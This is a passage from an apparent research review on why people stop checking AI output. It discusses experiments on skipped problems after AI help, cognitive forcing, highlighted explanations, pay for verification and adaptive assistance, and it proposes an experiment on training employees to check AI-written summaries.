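| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | P value for skipping |
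|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.02 |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.24 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.008 |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group. The later experiments avoided this problem by excluding people based on the initial test, which everyone took without AI.

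In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. Combining the second and third experiments gives an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). That is about as large as the effect Clay and colleagues found when they paid people for hard tasks, but in the opposite direction. The AI group skipped one extra problem for every 11 people in the second experiment and one for every five in the third.

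The instructions may account for some of this. In the second experiment, the control group read that they should take their time and use pen and paper, while the AI group read that they could ask the assistant for hints, answers or solutions. The control group in the third experiment was also encouraged to take their time. So by the final problems, the control group had heard that the researchers wanted patient work, while the AI group had heard that shortcuts were fine. A fairer comparison would have given both groups the same encouragement just before the researchers removed the assistant.

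Liu and colleagues also asked AI users in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who wanted to do as little work as possible may have both asked for answers and skipped problems. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but three easy sums are a poor measure of how hard someone is prepared to work.

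The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect outlasts the session or builds up over months. They also didn't measure whether people checked the AI's answers. In the fraction problems, the assistant had the correct answers, so a careful user had no errors to catch.

### When AI help raises motivation or improves learning

Many studies of teaching find that AI increases motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites a study in which Iranian students of English who received ChatGPT-assisted teaching became more motivated and wrote more accurately than a control group. It also cites an eight-week programme in which Chinese students who learned languages with AI tools became more motivated, apparently because they felt more capable, less anxious and more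 in control. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites further experiments with similar results. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement among employees, through more meaningful work and more confidence in their creativity.

These findings are compatible with those of Suqing Wu's team, whose participants lost motivation when they switched to unaided work. A student can similarly enjoy learning with a chatbot and still be bored by an exercise book. The employee does the checking unaided, so enthusiasm for the AI system may not extend to checking.

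What people ask AI to do also affects how much they learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version that gave hints instead of full answers prevented this loss. It also cites an AI tutor whose students learned more than students in active classroom lessons. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites *Coach not crutch*, which offers evidence that AI can improve people's writing skill even while it reduces their effort.

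AI can also free effort for harder work. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) points out that handing over part of a task leaves more working memory for the rest. The workers Lee and colleagues surveyed put less effort into gathering information and more into verifying it. If the employee used to spend two hours writing each summary, she could spend twenty minutes checking the AI system's version and still save most of that time. But somebody has to decide to use the time for checking, and an employer may prefer to give her more claims.

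People can lose the benefit if their role is too passive. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that workers who participate only passively in the early, creative stages may be less satisfied and produce worse work, and that the strongest writers may suffer most. An employee who only checks summaries also has a passive role, although summarising a damage report is less creative than the writing tasks in that study.

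### Three explanations for lower effort

Suppose the employee checks fewer summaries after a year with the AI system. She may have become less skilled, so her checks catch fewer errors or take more effort. She may have come to find effort less worthwhile or more unpleasant. Or she may have responded sensibly to a system that rarely makes mistakes.

The formula shows why we can't distinguish these changes from a record of her behaviour alone. If 10% of summaries are wrong, a check is worth 0.2 to her. The table shows how each kind of change could reduce that value to zero.

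| What changed | Value of a check |
|---|---|
| She catches 60% of errors instead of 80% | 0.10 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Effort costs her 0.8 instead of 0.6 | 0.10 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.8 = 0 |
| The system improves, and 7.5% of summaries are wrong instead of 10% | 0.075 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 = 0 |

The company would see the same drop in checking in each case, but its response should depend on the cause. If she has lost skill, she needs practice. If effort has lost value for her, rewarding it might help. If the system has improved, she may be right to check less, but the company may still want her to check because it gains more than she does from each caught error.

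Liu and colleagues favour explanations of the second kind. They suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so unaided work feels harder than it used to. Each use of AI would strengthen this expectation and make the next use more tempting. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't discover what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. This last explanation is about confidence, and could be true even if effort felt the same as before.

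The fraction results seem to reflect, at least partly, a difference in skill. In the second experiment, the AI group correctly answered about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the control group. The control group had also practised more, and one of the three final problems was identical to one from the practice phase, so people who had worked it out by hand had an advantage over those who had copied the answer.

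Skill explains the reading results less well, because five questions can't improve adults' reading much, though they might teach them how to handle that type of question. Yet people who had used AI skipped more questions and were right on about 83% of those they attempted, compared with 90% in the control group. Reduced effort seems a likelier cause, whether it came from the AI or from the instructions.

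Reliable help cannot directly explain why people skipped the final problems, because it was no longer available by then. It could still explain much of people's reliance on AI at work, where the system stays available. How sensible that reliance is depends on whether people judge the benefits correctly. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits on simple tasks. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) also examines misjudgements about AI use, on tasks that take less than five minutes. That research did not control for participants' motivation, so people with more at stake might judge better.

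### How to tell the explanations apart

To measure skill, researchers could plant errors in a set of summaries and pay people well for finding them without raising false alarms. If heavy AI users do as well as others when they have a strong reason to try, they have not lost the ability. Researchers could also test effort on a task that AI use can't have made anyone worse at, such as copying nonsense words, which Eisenberger had children do. Suqing Wu's team avoided some of the problem by giving people a different second task, but they measured how people felt about it, not how hard they would work.

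A different experiment could separate the effect of beliefs about reliability from a change in how much people value effort. A researcher could randomly assign employees to use a system that makes errors in 2% of summaries, use one that makes errors in 20%, or write their own. After a month, everyone would switch to the same new system and learn, truthfully, that 10% of its summaries are wrong. Suppose the groups believed this figure and were equally good at finding errors. If those who had used the more accurate system still checked less, they would probably have come to value effort less. Habit could produce the same difference, so the researcher should also ask how unpleasant the checks feel and offer an unrelated task that requires effort.

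An experiment by Maier and colleagues gives a first hint about the role of beliefs. They asked 704 people to practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Some earned more points for working independently. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only general guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result and 1 after asking for the full answer. Others received feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. Some received both the points and the feedback, some received neither, and a control group had no AI.

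Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points made a difference. The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47). If half would otherwise have asked, about a third would ask after getting the feedback. The feedback also raised the odds of success in a later test without AI by about 50%. Perhaps some participants hadn't realised what they lost by asking for answers, and worked harder once they knew. But the feedback may also have felt like a reprimand, and the points may have been worth too little to matter, so the experiment doesn't show that beliefs matter more than rewards in general.

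The insurance company could try something similar. It could audit a random sample of forwarded summaries and tell the staff how many were wrong. If they have been underestimating the error rate, they should start checking more. If they already knew the error rate and still skip checks the company considers worth doing, better information won't help, and the company will have to make checking easier or more rewarding.

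## AI tools that require or reward checking

If audits and better information don't get the employee to check, the company could change the software to make forwarding an unread summary slower or more awkward, as cognitive forcing does. It could also make checks easier or pay more for them. Experiments have tried all of these approaches with AI advice, mostly to see whether they reduce overreliance while they are in place.

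### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an answer and gave reasons for it. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions, because it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

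Three versions of the program used cognitive forcing. One showed the suggestion only if participants clicked a button. In another, participants gave their own answer first and could then revise it. A third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. Two ordinary versions showed the suggestion and the reasons immediately, and one of these also showed how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. For comparison, some participants worked without AI.

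| | No AI | Ordinary versions | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant accepted the AI's choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both ingredients right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced overreliance when participants chose which ingredient to remove, but they still did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. On a stricter measure, which counts only people who accepted the AI's whole suggestion, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be chance. Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient to remove about 72% of the time with the ordinary versions and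 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have led them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked and trusted the system least in the conditions where they did best against wrong advice. The evidence for this is mainly a correlation between ratings and performance. On average, people wanted to use the system only slightly less with forcing (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference could be chance. They found the forcing versions more complex but did not find the task more difficult. The correlation may mean that effective forcing annoys people, but someone who notices an AI's mistakes also has good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface.

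The employee's calculation shows why forcing people to check could work and still be unpopular. Her check is worth −0.2, and forwarding the summary unread is worth zero. Suppose the company makes forwarding an unread summary so awkward that it is worth −0.3. She now prefers to check, but she is worse off than before. She values effort no more than she did, so she will stop checking if the company removes the obstacle. She has to sit through a 30-second wait before every summary whether or not she checks, so the wait can help only if she uses the time to think.

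Each participant used two versions in turn, so some must have moved from a forcing version to an ordinary one. Comparing their answers could have shown whether the habit of thinking first continued after the forcing ended, but Buçinca and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them, and agreeing with "Thinking is not my idea of fun" lowers the score. The researchers took four statements from a widely used 18-statement version and split participants at the median into high and low groups.

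They conclude that forcing mostly helped the group high in need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people in that group got both ingredients right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. In the low group the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance. But on the choice of what to remove, the two groups gained about equally, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other also don't show that the gains differ, and the paper reports no direct test of this. A larger benefit for the high group is therefore plausible but uncertain.

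With the ordinary versions, people who scored high on the questionnaire, which asks whether they enjoy thinking, were no better than low scorers at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (8% and 9%). High scorers accepted the AI's wrong choice more often (77% of the time, compared with 50%), while low scorers made more mistakes of their own. High scorers did much better over all the questions, so they were not careless or bad at the task. They may enjoy solving problems without being inclined to question an answer that comes with sensible reasons.

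The group high in need for cognition also liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones (3.44 compared with 3.75), while the low group had no clear preference. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking prefer to decide for themselves when to do it, which would fit the finding that effort feels worse when it is required than when it is voluntary. People high in need for cognition seem to like some kinds of mental effort, but not necessarily checking.

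Researchers generally describe need for cognition as a stable personality trait, so a few weeks of using a tool is unlikely, though not impossible, to raise it much. The 2021 experiment measured it only once, after participants had already used one version of the program. To show that a tool raises need for cognition, researchers would have to measure it before and after people use the tool, and compare the change with that of people who used an ordinary tool.

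### Forcing with language models

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing with 214 people on writing tasks, where the AI's output is much longer than a suggestion about one ingredient. Participants received a task and some long material, such as a set of product reviews. The AI system produced a draft and a plan of how it would do the task. Three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. The first looked for the plan's hidden assumptions, the second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third did both. A control group went straight to the draft.

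Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises appeared to be no better and possibly worse. Yet users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose between designs by asking its staff which they preferred could pick the less effective one. These results suggest that a well-chosen question can improve scrutiny without making the work feel harder. They do not show that anyone enjoyed answering the question or would have asked it unprompted.

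Other results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, most markedly among participants low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may even have made people defer more to the AI, and mentions the alert fatigue of doctors who see too many warnings. The employee could easily develop similar fatigue. If the software asks her about hidden assumptions thirty times a day, she will probably learn which answer gets her to the next screen fastest.

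Gentler designs let the user decide whether to check. Kelley and colleagues list warnings, displays of the AI's reasoning and sincere apologies, and say that such designs have often improved error detection, speed or users' opinion of the tool. Forcing seems to reduce overreliance in some settings, but the results vary too much to assume that a particular design will work on a new task.

### Making checks cheaper or better paid

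A tool can also directly change how much effort checking takes and how much the user gains from it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

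Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could check it by following the line. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. It made no difference in small mazes, because people could easily solve those anyway. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and worked less well than highlighting. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

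The fourth study varied the payment. Its 114 participants worked on large mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Each half had about eight mazes, so the higher bonus could roughly double the basic pay of $4. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. This is good evidence that incentives can change how carefully people check while the incentives last, and it fits the theory of the expected value of control.

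Making the check easier had a larger effect than paying for it. In the statistical model, the higher bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93, and the highlighted route reduced it by 2.47. If these figures are changes in log-odds, as seems likely, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about 28% with the higher bonus and about 8% with the highlighted route. A tool that showed the employee the passage behind each figure might halve the effort of a check from 0.6 to 0.3. The check would then be worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to her, and she would do it without being paid for it or learning to value effort.

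The mazes were unusually easy to check because every error showed up as a line through a wall. A real AI system may point to an irrelevant passage, or it may omit the engineer's main warning and give no passage to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a task much more like the employee's, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of text and the AI highlighted the words that supported its answer. They stopped early because the effects they expected did not appear to be large, and they do not report the figures. They suggest that even five paragraphs were easy to skim. A 40-page report is harder to skim, so the idea may still work there, but the maze results are weak evidence that it does.

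Need for cognition had no clear influence on how much the highlighted route helped in large mazes. In medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that highlighting helped more when people had a lower need for cognition. If so, easier checks would help these people, who may benefit least from forcing.

The evidence on payment is also mixed. The bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity* made no significant difference. Unaided raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, while raters with one kind of AI assistance were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies of people answering questions alone or with a chatbot. In the pilot with incentives, accuracy was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons and conversations were slightly longer. But people who have longer conversations with a chatbot are not necessarily more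 critical of it. When users went from a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases. Payment may work best when people have an obvious way to check, as they did in the mazes.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study payment for checking. A worker chooses how much verification, s, to do, at a cost of s, and the employer pays a reward of 0.2 × s. The reward makes verification worthwhile for more workers and reduces the range of cases in which delegating to AI lowers quality, though the size of the benefit depends on workers' abilities. For the employee, a reward of a fifth of the cost would raise the value of her check only from −0.2 to −0.08, so she would need slightly more than a third to make checking worthwhile. The model assumes that the employer can observe how much verification a worker does, which isn't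 possible with software that only counts clicks. The reward also leaves the worker's dislike of effort unchanged, so nothing in the model suggests that she would check more once the reward ends.

### Adapting the help to the person

A tool could also choose what help to give each user. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a program in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For each question, the program could give no help, give only a relevant fact, give a recommendation with a reason, or show the recommendation only if the user clicked a button. It had learned from 142 earlier participants which kind of help worked best, depending on factors such as a user's need for cognition and previous answers.

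What counts as "best" depends on a formula that the designer chooses:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is whether the user answers the current question correctly, d is whether she later answers a similar question correctly without AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the later answer. Suppose that giving a recommendation leads to 75% correct answers now and 50% later, while giving only a fact leads to 60% at both times. The program would give the recommendation if λ were 0 and only the fact if λ were above 0.6. A designer could in principle redefine d as whether the user later checks an answer without being asked, and the program would then select for help that makes such checks more likely.

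In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate with the versions designed for immediate accuracy than with a program that always gave a recommendation and a reason. But those versions had information about when the AI's recommendation was wrong and could withhold it, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If a company's software could identify which summaries were wrong, the employee would not need to check them. The improvement in accuracy is therefore little evidence of how carefully people checked the AI's recommendations.

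Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from the version designed for learning than from the one designed for accuracy. The difference disappeared in the second, larger experiment, possibly because participants had fewer questions to learn from.

Among people low in need for cognition, those who received only a fact from the AI and had to draw their own conclusion learned more than those who also received a recommendation, but they also went along with the AI more often when it was wrong. Both results were only just significant (P = 0.04). When the AI was wrong, the fact it gave was true but irrelevant, so participants may have thought about it carefully and found it convincing. If so, a tool that rewarded people for engaging with an AI's reasons could make them work harder and still leave them overreliant.

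When the study put the AI's recommendation behind a button, people who scored high on need for cognition opened it 52% of the time, and people who scored low opened it 21% of the time. The high scorers showed more interest in information, but that information was the AI's own answer. An employee with a high score might ask the AI system more questions about a summary without opening the engineer's report.

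Participants also rated the statement "I enjoyed this task". None of the versions significantly changed these ratings in either experiment. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition who learned more also enjoyed the task more, so learning did not have to reduce enjoyment. It is unclear which caused which, since people who liked the task may have paid more attention. A single question about the whole task also cannot show how people felt while deciding whether to trust a recommendation.

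Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had more success with learning in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicted what a person was likely to choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later decisions without AI more than ordinary explanations did, and did not reduce accuracy. Such explanations might make the employee a better and therefore quicker checker. This would lower the effort a check takes without changing how she values effort.

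### After the reward stops

None of these experiments tests whether a tool can make people want to check. Testing that would require rewarding people for checking AI output, removing the reward and then measuring how much they still check. A search of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 on rewards for checking AI returned nine papers, none of which appeared to do this. This single search was not thorough, and it would miss older studies and those published only in psychology or management journals. Such a study may exist, but it does not seem well known among researchers who study overreliance.

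Research on paid fact-checking has a related gap about what people do when the pay ends. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), for example, examines a scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo, and its lessons are about how to run such a scheme. It concludes that rewards can quickly increase the amount of correcting people do, but that payment does little to reduce the effort of investigating difficult claims, and that platforms also need to provide tools and reviewers.

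The maze study may already provide limited evidence on whether extra checking outlasts a higher bonus. About half of its participants should have earned 50 cents per maze before dropping to 1 cent, while the others started at 1 cent. If those who had earned 50 cents accepted fewer wrong answers at 1 cent than those who started there, some of their extra scrutiny would have persisted. If they accepted more, the drop in pay may have discouraged them. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would be easy to make, but each person saw only about two wrong answers at each rate, the lower bonus was not zero, and the 1-cent mazes came immediately after the 50-cent ones. The bonus also rewarded right answers rather than effort.

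### An experiment that could settle the question

A proper test would randomly assign people who use an AI tool at work to four groups for about a month. Everyone would check similar AI answers, with the same share of planted errors, against sources and receive the same total pay.

The effort group would earn bonuses for marking the passage that supports or contradicts each claim, whether or not the answer was wrong. The checks would be about equally difficult, so that participants could not just learn that hard-looking answers pay well. The accuracy group would earn bonuses for catching errors and lose some for rejecting correct answers. Each person in the third group would receive the same bonuses as a partner in the effort group, regardless of their own work. Because these random bonuses might discourage effort, a fourth group would receive a fixed wage. To keep the totals equal, researchers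 could give each group the same weekly sum and divide it by points within the effort and accuracy groups.

Three weeks after the bonuses stopped, participants would use a different AI tool, on a different subject, for what appeared to be an unrelated employer. They would receive a fixed payment and could finish early by accepting answers unread, so the alternative to checking would be free time rather than a blank screen. The researchers would tell all groups the tool's true error rate. The tool would record whether participants opened the sources, but nothing would suggest to them that it was doing so. Participants would therefore have to agree beforehand to take part in a study that withheld some details, and the researchers would have to explain everything afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

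The researchers would measure how many answers people checked, how many errors they caught and how much correct advice they rejected. They would have to measure enjoyment in a later session, because asking about it during the unpaid work would reveal their interest in checking. Everyone would check the same answers in that session, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who had chosen to check, who probably like it more than others do. Participants would rate how they felt before learning whether each answer was right.

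The later session could also measure how much people want to avoid the effort of checking. In their fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered people a choice between a harder version of the task for 100 credits and an easier one for fewer, then adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to estimate the amount at which a person would be indifferent. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted routes than for written directions. Researchers could use the same method to find how much pay people would give up to avoid a check. If the effort group would give up less than the others, they would have come to mind checking less, even if they did not enjoy it.

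Different results would have different explanations, as the table shows. Each row compares the effort group with the fixed-wage group.

| Result after the bonuses stop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More checks, and people would give up less pay to avoid one | Checking has become less costly to them |
| More checks, and higher enjoyment during them | People have come to enjoy checking |
| More checks, but no change in enjoyment or in the pay people would give up | Habit, or a belief that checking is useful |
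| More errors caught per check, but no more checks | Greater skill |
| More right and wrong answers rejected, but no more checks | Greater suspicion |

The first result could still come from practice, since people who are quicker at a check have less reason to avoid it. To test this, the researchers should also pay everyone well to find errors in the same final set of answers and compare how long they take. An unpaid session with the original tool would show whether the bonuses had made people less interested in the task. Giving participants the full need for cognition questionnaire before the training and again after the unpaid session would show whether rewarded checking can change that trait.

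If effort training works as the theory of learned industriousness predicts, the effort group should check more than the other three. It may check only slightly more than the accuracy group, since Lin and colleagues found mixed results in a similar comparison. If the two groups checked equally often, a company might as well pay for accuracy.

The experiment would need about 320 people in each group, or nearly 1,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups as large as the one Clay and colleagues found between sums (0.22 standard deviations). If the effect were half as large after three weeks and a change of tool, each group would need about 1,300 people. The researchers should also invite everyone back for the unpaid work, including those who quit the training. Otherwise, if people who hated marking passages left the effort group, the remaining members would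 seem keener to check even if the training had no effect.
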